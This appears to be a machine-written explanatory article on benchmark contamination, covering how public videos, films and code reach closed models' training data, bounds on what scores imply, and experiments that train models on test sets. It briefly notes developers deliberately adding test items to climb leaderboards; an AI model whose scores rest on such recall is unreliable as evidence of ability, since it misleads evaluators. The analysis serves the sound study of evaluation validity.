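# Evaluating closed AI models that may have trained on a benchmark's public sources

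## How tests are built from public material and what a closed model may have seen

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a grading method, that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks for language and video models are built from public online material, such as YouTube and Bilibili clips, films, GitHub repositories or research papers. Real footage and real software are useful because their outcomes are known, such as whether the experiment in a clip worked or a programmer's repair passed its tests. But AI companies gather training material from the same places. Companies that offer closed models, which are available only as a service, publish neither the training data nor the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A high score from such a model may reflect ability at the task, recall of the material behind it, or both.

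Exposure means that a model's training data included some material. Exposure counts as contamination when it could change the model's score on the benchmark.

### From public material to test item

Suppose a benchmark's makers choose a scene from a well-known film and ask why the clerk hides the letter before her brother comes in. They write the right answer and three wrong ones. The film is the source, and the question, the options and the answer marked correct together form the item. A model receives the scene and the question, and a script compares its choice with the marked answer. Film benchmarks follow this pattern with variations.

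A coding task starts from a public record of a bug and its fix. For example, a user of an open-source program reports on GitHub that dates before 1970 come out wrong, and a developer fixes the bug and adds tests to check the fix. The benchmark's makers give the model the bug report and the code from before the fix, then run the developer's tests on the code the model writes. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has audited for signs of recall, has tasks of this kind. The fix was public before anyone made a task from it, whereas the answer to the film question took its final form only when someone wrote the question, though a plot summary may well contain the substance of it.

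Benchmarks for video generators, which are models that produce video from a text instruction and often a starting image, can take both the starting image and a reference recording from public videos. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 204 laboratory tasks made from videos on Bilibili and YouTube and from two existing research collections. Fu and colleagues screened the videos by hand for a clear view of the work and cut them into clips that average 4.5 seconds for a single step and 12.7 seconds for a short procedure. An AI model drafted a description of the objects and actions in each clip, human annotators corrected it, and the corrected description became the basis of a written instruction. The generator under test receives the instruction and the clip's opening frame, and has to produce what comes next. A grader may compare the output with the rest of the real clip. Fu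 and colleagues treat that recording as only one valid way to carry out the procedure, and they grade with a checklist of required actions and results, not by likeness to the recording.

### Three levels of exposure

In the mildest case, the model has seen only the source material. A model trained on the film, its subtitles or a few reviews could answer some questions about the plot without using the scene it is shown, although nothing in that data would indicate which question is on the test. In the coding example, an early copy of the repository familiarises the model with how the program is organised, while a later copy also contains the repair.

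Researchers disagree about whether exposure to a test's source text counts as contamination. *Latxa* (2024), which presents a language model for Basque, reports that test passages appeared in the training documents without the questions and answers beside them, and so does not treat those items as contaminated. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) does count such exposure, calling it "raw text contamination", and gives the example of tests based on Wikipedia, which is common in training data. The second view seems safer. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, for GPT-2 Large, training on data from the same domain as a test was often as beneficial as training on the test data themselves. GPT-2 Large is small by present standards, and data from the same domain are not quite the same as an item's source, but the finding still makes source exposure hard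 to dismiss.

A model may also have seen a test item without its answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) calls this input contamination, and uses input-and-label contamination for cases where the correct answers are present too. Input contamination can help a model adapt to the test's topics, phrasing and format. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* adds a related case, exposure to the guidelines that annotators followed when they labelled the data, which would give a model an advantage over one that had to infer the task from a few examples or none. Within one test, exposure to the source text can also differ from exposure to the items. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) measured how much several tests overlapped with a large public collection of web text. One of them was QNLI, in which a model decides whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a given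 question. The study checked QNLI's sentences and questions separately, and found that one had the largest overlap among the tests compared and the other had the smallest.

The most serious level of exposure is when the training data contains the answers. A model can then learn to copy the text "instead of actually solving the task", as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* puts it, and *NLP Evaluation in trouble* considers an experiment completely invalid if the answers to the evaluation set are in the training data. This is reasonable as a claim about what the experiment can prove, but it doesn't mean the model's score is all recall, since a model trained on an answer may still be able to work it out.

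For video generators, the levels partly overlap. The clip behind a LabInstruct task is both the source and a correct answer, so a generator that had trained on the clip and could continue it from the first frame would presumably satisfy the checklist. The instruction adds less protection than one might expect. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* describes adding text captions to the training videos, at several levels of detail, with the help of Gemini models. A clip with a machine-written caption is similar to a clip with an instruction that a machine drafted from the same footage.

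### Memorisation and recall

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the training material better. It does not store a copy of each document or video, and most individual passages cannot be recovered from the weights. A model has memorised a passage or clip if its weights retain enough to reproduce at least part of it. Recall happens at test time, when the model produces an answer or a clip from that memory instead of working it out from the input.

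*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that repetition is a main driver of memorisation, that larger models memorise more, and that removing duplicates from the training data reduces the effect. A scene that thousands of people have posted, quoted and discussed is therefore more likely to be recalled than a pipetting demonstration with forty views. Exact repetition is not necessary, though, because the survey also describes "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a text together from many passages that only partly overlap with it. Another test it describes counts a text as memorised if some prompt much shorter than the text can elicit it. Both ideas extend memorisation well beyond word-for-word copying, which matters for how test material reaches a model.

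### How test material gets into training data

Test material most obviously enters training data through web scraping, the automatic copying of web pages on a large scale. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list it first among the mechanisms they describe, since a scraper that copies a benchmark's repository takes in the questions and the answer key together. Test material can also arrive indirectly, through blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that keep a problem's structure but change its surface details, or through forum threads that discuss the same film or software fault. Fine-tuning, a later stage of training, uses smaller sets of examples chosen to make the model follow instructions or perform particular tasks, and these may include questions that closely resemble a benchmark's. In the last route Reddy and Karmakar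 describe, a developer deliberately includes test items to climb a leaderboard. A model can pick up test material by the other routes without anyone intending it.

Companies can filter out exact copies of well-known tests, but paraphrases and translations are harder to catch. These are semantic duplicates, texts with the same content as a test item in different words. For example, a Spanish discussion of the clerk and her letter would pass any filter that searches for the English question. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that counts even synonym substitution or translation as contamination, and research that found contamination crossing from one language to another.

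Test items can also reach a model less visibly, through synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI model. If an older model has memorised a test item, the exercises it writes may pass the item's content to a newer one. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, confirms that the company used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data. Google also states there that it trains AI models on users' chats with the Gemini Apps, subject to its terms and to consent where the law requires it. A researcher who pastes a benchmark question into such a chat may therefore be contributing it to a later model. Neither practice shows that any particular benchmark has leaked, but both mean that keeping an answer key off the web does not fully protect it.

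A model's training cutoff, the date after which material is said to be absent from its training data, offers some protection against source exposure. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, ten months before the model's release in the European Union, and adds that it may periodically update models after this date. To judge source exposure, evaluators have to compare the cutoff with the date the source material was uploaded, because a benchmark released in 2026 may consist of clips that have been on YouTube since 2019.

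### Closed, open-weight and open-data models

When researchers have the training data in hand, they can search it. The method in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and looks up each string in the collection of text. With *S* as the set of strings from one question, the overlap is

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings in } S \text{ that occur at least once in the collection}}{\text{number of strings in } S}$$

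A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) used a similar kind of search to compare 13 benchmarks with the training data of Llama 1, an early language model from Meta. For eight of the benchmarks, it marked more than half of the test samples as contaminated on average.

The figures need careful interpretation. For question-and-answer benchmarks, *Infini-gram mini* searches only for the questions, because an answer may be a single letter or number that occurs everywhere. A dirty result therefore does not show whether the answer appeared along with the question. Very short items can match by chance, as the Latxa developers found with a test whose questions had a median length of four words. Text matching also misses paraphrases. Video has no equally simple check, because cropping, re-encoding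 or replacing the soundtrack changes the file without changing the content.

An outsider cannot search a closed model's training data. They can search the open web for the test questions instead, as Reddy and Karmakar did, but Reddy and Karmakar concede that finding a question online does not prove a model memorised it, and that their search tool does not mirror any company's training collection.

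Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, present the same problem. With the weights, researchers can run closer experiments on a model and be sure that it will not change between tests. But they cannot read off whether a given Bilibili clip was in the training data, because the weights are billions of numbers with no index of the material that shaped them. Only an open-data model, whose developer also publishes the training data, permits a direct search. Fu and colleagues tested six open-weight generators and two commercial ones, and the question of exposure applies to every one whose developer has not released its training data.

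### What is on record about video models

At least one large company, Google, has confirmed that it trains on public web video. CNBC's *Creators say they didn’t know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025) reported that Google was drawing on YouTube's catalogue of 20 billion videos to train Gemini and the video generator Veo 3. Google said it trains on only a subset of the videos and honours its agreements with creators, but the size of the subset is unknown. Creators cannot opt out of this use by Google, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*.

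Google's technical documents are less specific than its answer to reporters. In the Veo 3 card, Google describes the training set as audio, video and image data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a newer generator, adds text to the list and still names no source. The Gemini 3 Pro summary, a type of document that European Union law now requires, has a field for the most relevant internet domains that the provider crawled. Google described sectors there (educational, government, legal and research) but gave no domain names. OpenAI is similarly broad in its *Sora 2 System Card*, where it lists information that is publicly available on the internet, comes from partners, or comes from users and its own trainers. OpenAI has since withdrawn the Sora product, as of April 26, 2026.

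Most of the remaining evidence comes from leaks and lawsuits. The evidence about Runway, which makes video generators, is unusually concrete. In 2024, 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* described a leaked document that showed a company-wide effort to collect such videos. A journalist writing at iMEdD Lab later searched The Atlantic's database of video training sets and found 11,604 videos from the New York Times's YouTube channel, over 8,000 of them in a single set compiled by Runway. A benchmark's makers could look up their own clips in such a database, but it doesn't prove that every video listed went into a finished model.

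Recent court rulings have allowed lawsuits over alleged video scraping to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations are true. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that ByteDance, the company behind the Seedance generators, must face a suit over the alleged scraping of YouTube videos for models such as MagicVideo, as MediaPost reported in *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). Similar claims are going ahead against Snap and Apple, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Amazon, facing a suit over its generator Nova Reel, has replied that the claims are "entirely speculative" because the creators have not linked the model to certain datasets, as Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports. Whether or not this defence succeeds, anyone who tests a closed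 model from outside has the same difficulty linking it to specific data. There is good reason to think that several of these models trained on public web video in bulk, but there is almost never a way to show that one of them trained on a particular clip.

### The missing comparison

Small differences in exposure could change how models rank. Over all the LabInstruct tasks, the open-weight MiniMax H3 scored 46.3 out of 100, and the two commercial models, Seedance 2.0 and Wan 3.0, scored 45.1 and 44.4. Nothing indicates that any of the three trained on the benchmark's clips, but if one had gained two points by doing so, the gain would exceed the 1.9 points between first and third place. Ruling this out would require training each model again in the same way but without the exposure, which nobody outside the company that made it can do. Outside evaluators therefore have to estimate indirectly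 how much of the score would remain without the exposure.

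## What a score implies when exposure is unknown

Simple arithmetic limits how much of a score exposure can explain. Let *s* be the score, meaning the share of a test's items that the model gets right, and let *e* be the share of items on which exposure helps. The model's success rate on those items is *r*, and *c* is the rate it would have without exposure. If *c* is equal across all items, then

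$$s = e\,r + (1-e)\,c$$

Of these quantities, an outside evaluator knows only *s*. But *r* cannot exceed 1, so the items where exposure helps contribute at most *e* to the score, and the other items must supply the rest. This gives a lower bound on the success rate without exposure:

$$c \ge \frac{s-e}{1-e}$$

### Working with the bound

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 film questions correctly. If exposure helps on 20 of them, the model got at least 60 of the other 80 right without help, so *c* is at least 0.75. If exposure helps on 50, the model got at least 30 of the other 50 right without help, and the bound drops to 0.60. If exposure helps on 80, recall could account for the whole score and the bound is 0. When each question has four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time, so recall on about 73 questions and guessing on the rest could account for the score.

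These are worst cases because they assume the model gets every exposed question right. If it got only 90% of 50 exposed questions right, *c* would be 0.70 instead of 0.60.

If a rival model, known not to have been exposed, scores 0.70 on the same test, the first model's ten-point lead is secure only if its bound stays above 0.70, which requires *e* to be below one third. For a rival with score *t*, the threshold is (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), so a little exposure can put a small lead in doubt. A lead of 0.80 over 0.78 is in doubt once exposure helps on about 9% of the items. The same formula works for graded scores between 0 and 1. For the 1.9 points between first and third place on LabInstruct, the threshold is about seven of the 204 tasks. Fu and colleagues cut those tasks from only 81 videos, so in the worst case exposure to a handful of videos would be enough to put that lead in doubt.

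The formula gives no answer until someone puts a limit on *e*. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, deals with the same problem in surveys where some of the recorded answers are wrong. It calls a mixture of good and bad data "a formalism without content" unless the researcher assumes an upper limit on the share of errors. Nobody outside the company can supply that limit for a closed model, but an evaluator can still calculate how large *e* would have to be before a conclusion failed. Economists call this value a breakdown point, and *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski with first formally defining it in 1995. In the example the breakdown point is one third, so the evaluator has to judge whether exposure on a third of the items is plausible, which it easily could be for questions about famous films.

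### When the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is probably that *c* is the same for every item. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes contaminated sampling, where errors are independent of the true values, from corrupted sampling, where they may not be. A test resembles corrupted sampling if the exposed items are harder or easier than the rest. Without exposure, the model might then have failed all of those items, so its success rate over the whole test is only guaranteed to be at least *s* − *e*. For a score of 0.80, the bounds of 0.75 and 0.60 fall to 0.60 and 0.30. The lead over the rival at 0.70 is then secure only if *e* is below 0.10.

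What a score implies depends partly on which items the model has seen. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear verbatim in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and distribute them less widely. If so, the original bound still holds and is slightly conservative, since the model would have done better on the exposed items even without having seen them.

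On film questions, however, exposure may help most where the model is weakest. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote 779 multiple-choice questions about 61 films and checked which ones language models could answer from a film's title and year alone. The models knew more about common topics of discussion, such as symbolism and representation, than about specific visual details. If symbolism is also harder for a model to work out from the screen, the original bound is too generous.

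The threshold of one third also depends on exposure never lowering a score. If that holds, the rival's own exposure doesn't matter, because it could only have raised the rival's 0.70. Without that assumption, uncertainty about both models' exposure matters. In a randomised trial where some recorded outcomes are unusable, the range of possible differences between the two treatments is as wide as the unusable shares of the two groups added together (*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, 2026). If a fifth of each model's results were similarly unusable, the range would span 40 points, far more than the ten-point lead.

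Rankings are more reliable when the models have the same exposure. If *e* and *r* are equal for two models, the difference between their scores is (1 − *e*) times the difference between their values of *c*. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks. At *e* = 0.5, a real difference of ten points appears as five.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found little sign of unequal exposure among 47 publicly released models on four language benchmarks. They compared each model's results on the original questions and on paraphrases, reasoning that a model loses the advantage of having memorised a question when the wording changes. The model rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation that gave some models an advantage, the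 ranking changed noticeably only when that advantage reached about 16 percentage points.

This is reassuring about those models, but less so about tests made from films and videos. Most of the 47 are old, and a paraphrase removes only the benefit of having seen the wording. A model that had trained on a film's plot summary would do equally well on the original question and its paraphrase. Xiao and Cheng also note that their method cannot detect exposure that all the models share equally, so it supports the ranking but not the scores.

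Finally, the bound treats *s* as exact. On 100 questions, a score of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.04, so chance alone could move it by several percentage points.

### Why low scores are easier to interpret

If exposure can only help, a model's score is never lower than *c*, its success rate without exposure. A score of 0.20 then means that *c* is at most 0.20, however much the model has seen. A score of 0.80 is compatible with any *c* from 0 to 0.80 unless there is a limit on *e*. A low score is therefore strong evidence that the model cannot do the task as tested, but a high score is ambiguous. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) accordingly recommends treating results on public benchmarks as an upper bound. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that models' scores may be similar but differ substantially in credibility.

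The best result on the film benchmark was 61.1%, from Gemini 3 Flash with the full video and sound, whereas experts reached 82.0% on a sample of questions about ten of the films. Any training on text about the films may have raised Gemini's score, but is unlikely to explain why it scored below the experts. The comparison is rough, though, because Bamman and colleagues had first discarded 151 questions to bring the models' accuracy without the film down to chance, which makes the test harder for models in particular.

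Recall can also lower a score when a tester changes a familiar item so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often scored less than half as high on 158 school-level problems with subtly altered conditions as on the originals. The models may have taken the changes for typing errors, but telling them that each problem was correct as written helped only somewhat. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes a similar effect when the rules of arithmetic themselves change. The models often gave the answer from ordinary arithmetic, and even Qwen2.5 32B, which had begun to adapt to the new rules, did so more often than chance would explain. These are old models, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

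Memorization could also make a video generator fail at something it can otherwise do. In one LabInstruct task, two hands slide a pair of hangers along a lever arm, from the marks numbered 8 and 6 to the marks numbered 2. If a tester changed the instruction to stop the hangers at 4, a generator that continued the original clip from memory would fail. It might still follow the new instruction correctly with a lever it had never seen.

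However, a score can fall on changed items even when nothing has leaked, so a fall does not prove recall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

Low scores can also have causes unrelated to exposure. The smallest model in the *MatheMagic* experiments, Qwen2.5 0.5B, broke the required answer format 61.5% of the time when given no examples. The test may also be faulty. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite OpenAI's audit of 138 coding tasks that a strong model had not consistently solved. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. A low score is good evidence of inability only if the items and the grading are sound.

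### Whether recall counts as ability

Some researchers think a model's score supports no claim about its ability if the model may have seen the benchmark's sources. Reddy and Karmakar come close to this view when they compare a contaminated model to someone who has already seen the exam. In that case, a high score doesn't show what a high score on a person's first attempt would, although they allow that it reflects a mixture of memory and other processes.

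Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, go further. They observe that contamination "can rarely be ruled out" and then attribute strong results to overlap between training and test data. The observation justifies doubt but not that conclusion, because being unable to exclude recall is not evidence that recall occurred. The strict view also discounts high scores too heavily where there is a credible limit on *e*. If exposure helps on no more than a fifth of the items, a model that scores 0.80 would still score at least 0.60 without exposure, even if the exposed items are unusually hard. Where no limit is credible, the strict view is right about a high score taken alone.

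However, knowledge of the sources is arguably part of ability for some uses. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that models can answer many items in well-known tests, such as MMLU and TriviaQA, by recalling a stored fact or definition. This is a problem when measuring reasoning, but people who use a model to look up facts want it to have stored them. The argument applies better to knowledge of the source than to knowledge of the item, because memorising "B" as the answer to a question about a film teaches a model nothing about the film.

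Both views leave out what the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing being measured. By this definition, a recalled answer can be good evidence for one claim and no evidence for another.

Bamman and colleagues ask how the camera is positioned in *His Girl Friday* as Hildy enters the room to talk to Earl Williams. They also ask what a character's dishwashing symbolises during a song in a different film. Suppose a model answers both questions correctly from film criticism it read in training. Its answers are no evidence that it understands films by watching them, which is why the researchers treat answers from the title alone as contamination. But they are the right evidence for a claim that the model can help students discuss classic Hollywood.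 Someone who holds the strict view would discard the answers in both cases, which seems wasteful when the claim is about helping students.

How much weight each question deserves also depends on the intended claim. The models knew less about specific visuals, so a correct answer about the camera is better evidence of watching than a correct answer about symbolism. A film's popularity is of limited use in weighting questions. On the questions left after filtering, three closed models tended to do worse on films with more search results, but filtering had already removed many of the questions on which popularity would have helped.

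In another LabInstruct task, a gloved finger presses the "ZERO" button on a digital scale, and the display changes from 2.87 g to 0.00 g. A video generator that recalled the source clip would still help a student who only wanted to know how to zero a scale. This supports counting recall as ability, at least for this use.

Fu and colleagues, however, want to know whether a generator can show a procedure in a particular workspace, starting from a picture of it. A laboratory whose bench appears in no public video needs this ability, and a recalled clip is no evidence of it. But what a generator has learned from hundreds of other videos of scales would carry over to a new bench. For this claim, "without exposure" should therefore mean that the generator has not trained on the clip in question, even if it has trained on other laboratory footage. The researchers do not claim that their benchmark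 is free of contamination, and they acknowledge that nobody can reliably audit commercial models for it. It is more reasonable to read their scores as measuring performance on these public procedures, with performance on an unfamiliar bench still uncertain, than to take the strict view that the scores are no evidence of ability.

### How well benchmarks define what they measure

Many benchmark makers do not state their claim precisely enough to settle such cases. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with the language model GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered the same questions about each. Two reviewers read a sample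 of 46 papers independently and agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.524 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review left out benchmarks that require audio or video, so its percentages do not directly describe film or laboratory tests.

Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts. In 61.2% of cases the concept had several parts, as when a test of film understanding combines eyesight, memory and inference. Makers reused data from existing benchmarks in 42.6% of cases. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

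Evaluators can gather evidence of a benchmark's validity by checking whether its scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities and not with scores on tests of unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 benchmarks. Exposure could also make this check misleading, since scores on two tests made from the same famous films might correlate only because the models had read about those films.

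Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to build in tests for contamination, keep some items private, and investigate whether the source materials, or similar data, appear in common training collections. They did not count how many benchmarks already do this, because the questions they asked about each reviewed article did not cover contamination.

When a task requires background knowledge that the benchmark is not meant to measure, the reviewers also suggest testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. They want to avoid penalising a model for facts it lacks, but the same test could help detect recall by showing that a model knows too much about the source.

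*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the harsher view that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity. The worked example in Bean and colleagues' review suggests a more limited conclusion. They examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, even though contamination had probably contributed to rising scores. They were more cautious about treating those scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

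## Experiments that train models on test material on purpose

Outside evaluators cannot find out which test items a closed model has seen, but they can train their own model on test items and measure the effect on its score. They choose how many items the model sees and how often, and they train a second model in the same way but without the items. If the first model outscores the second by more than chance would explain, exposure to the items caused the difference, and the gap shows how large the effect is.

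Searching a model's training data can't show whether a test item changed the model's behavior, because a model can see an item in training without behaving any differently (Singh, 2026, *LeakScale*). Singh adds that the exposed items in an ordinary test may be easier or more popular than the rest. Singh therefore wrote 2,048 tasks whose answers nobody could work out. In a simplified version, a program has to keep all orders above a certain limit, and the limit for customer code K7 is 40, 55, 70 or 85. Only a private list shows which value belongs to the code. Singh trained one copy of a model on the list entries for half of the tasks and another copy on the entries for the other half, repeating each entry 32 times in each of two formats. For every task, one copy had therefore seen the answer and the other had not.

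Without the answer, the models scored about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. Exposure raised this by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, and most of the gain remained when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. The exposed models still got most tasks wrong. Of the two models tested, Gemma 4 31B gained more on database queries and Mistral 7B gained more on Python programs, so an evaluator could not subtract the same correction from every score.

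### Copies of a test in pretraining data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added test material during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. They trained dozens of small models, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters (weights), on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models trained on more text, so one copy made up about 0.2% of the smallest model's training text and 0.02% of the largest's.

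With ten or fewer copies of the test material in their training data, the models solved almost nothing, like otherwise identical models trained without it. With around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. The models were reciting the answers, since none solved more than 0.04% of the problems when the researchers reworded them or changed the numbers.

The most striking result concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss *L* on the MATH solutions, with *C* as the amount of computing used in training and *R* as the number of copies:

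$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as *C* grows, so *E*(*R*), the irreducible error, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For clean text it was 3.594, which corresponds to giving each correct token a probability of about 2.7%. With 316 copies it was 0.0347, which corresponds to about 97%. Almost every model that trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594, the loss the fitted curve predicts for unlimited computing on clean text.

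This result is easy to over-read because the curve is extrapolated from very small models and a lower loss did not lead to a higher score. According to the curve, models that had seen one copy predicted the solutions better than any clean model could, but they still solved almost none of the problems.

Longer training weakened the effect of contamination. The researchers trained some models for up to 16 times as long, adding new web text but no more copies of the test, so the test made up a smaller share of the training data. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems similarly helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raised the loss of those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, however, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases, which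 suggests that the models were learning some mathematics while forgetting memorised solutions. A lower test score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect fading recall.

Recall also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, a model always chooses the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

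Long answers suffered most, because a recited solution can go wrong at any token. A model with a 99% chance of recalling each token correctly would get through 100 tokens about 37% of the time, but through 400 tokens only about 2% of the time. In practice the chance improves along the way, since each recalled token helps to predict the next. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token *t* as *E* + *A t*<sup>−*α*</sup>, which gives the probability of reciting a solution of *T* tokens as

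$$P(T) \approx \exp\!\left(-E\,(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{\,1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

If *E* is clearly above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is below 1, it still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, it levels off, and the model has a fair chance of reciting a solution of any length. Raising the temperature in effect lowers *α*, so a model that recites a solution perfectly at temperature 0 can depart from it at temperature 1. Length doesn't protect a multiple-choice question about a film in this way, because the model only has to recall a single letter.

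### The same problem in different words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open-data language model. They searched all the data from three later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They ranked the training texts by closeness to each test item using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. For two programming tests, they then gave Gemini 3 Flash up to 100 close matches per item from each of five data collections and asked it whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item. Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash accepted.

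The search found duplicates for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues consider their percentages of duplicated problems lower bounds because they searched only part of the data. However, a single mistaken match is enough to mark a problem as duplicated, and each problem had hundreds of chances for one. In a hand-checked sample of 190 pairs, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, so the totals depend heavily on the second check.

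Many of these duplicates are probably not leaks. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another function that does this, so a model that learned from the duplicate has learned to flatten lists.

ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, is a clearer case. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, which the Olmo team has since corrected. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training rewards its successful attempts. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. But nobody can separate the copies' effect from that of the other training in the stage without a comparison model trained the same way on data that excludes them.

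The researchers therefore fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of a test's items, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested the model on both halves. MuSR, the first test in the table, consists of long murder mysteries with two suspects. The table gives the range of results where there were several kinds of semantic duplicate.

| Accuracy (%) | Before fine-tuning | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Semantic duplicates, seen half | Semantic duplicates, unseen half |
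|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had never seen as on those it had. Training on texts that were only close to MuSR items in the embedding ranking did not produce this gain, so a similar topic was not enough. The model probably improved on the unseen mysteries because they all follow one recipe, which a model can learn from half of them. Claude's worked answers may also have helped, since a better teacher model led to larger gains. On ZebraLogic, by contrast, training on semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered accuracy, perhaps because those puzzles differed too much from the originals.

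Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it reaches unseen items of the same test but not related tests. Their evidence that gains don't reach related tests is weak. Olmo 3's score stayed at about 28% on the test they paired with MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, so the model may have been unable to show any gain. They paired ZebraLogic with a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The only closely related test on which Olmo 3 did reasonably well was HumanEval, which they paired with MBPP. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised its HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which is ordinary generalisation.

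A further experiment used a dose closer to what the researchers had found in real data, about four duplicates of a given item per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were semantic duplicates of MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the exposed models beat their clean twins by 13 to 17 points on seen items and by 10 to 11 points on unseen ones, though part of Olmo 3's lead on unseen items arose because its clean twin got worse. The dose is also less realistic than it sounds, because it comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widely duplicated, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. And because the researchers duplicated 125 items at once, duplicates from a single test made up 5% of the training examples.

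### Test data at the end of training

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, built a family of open French and English language models and, late in training, trained one version of each on a mix that included the test sets of common benchmarks. For the model with 8 billion parameters, they used this mix for the last 100 billion tokens. The model matched the average score of Qwen-2-7B, an ordinary model of similar size, only once test data made up 16% of the mix. Even at 75%, with hundreds of passes through the test data, its scores were not perfect. At still higher shares the model memorised the items, but a small mismatch between the training and test formats led to very low scores.

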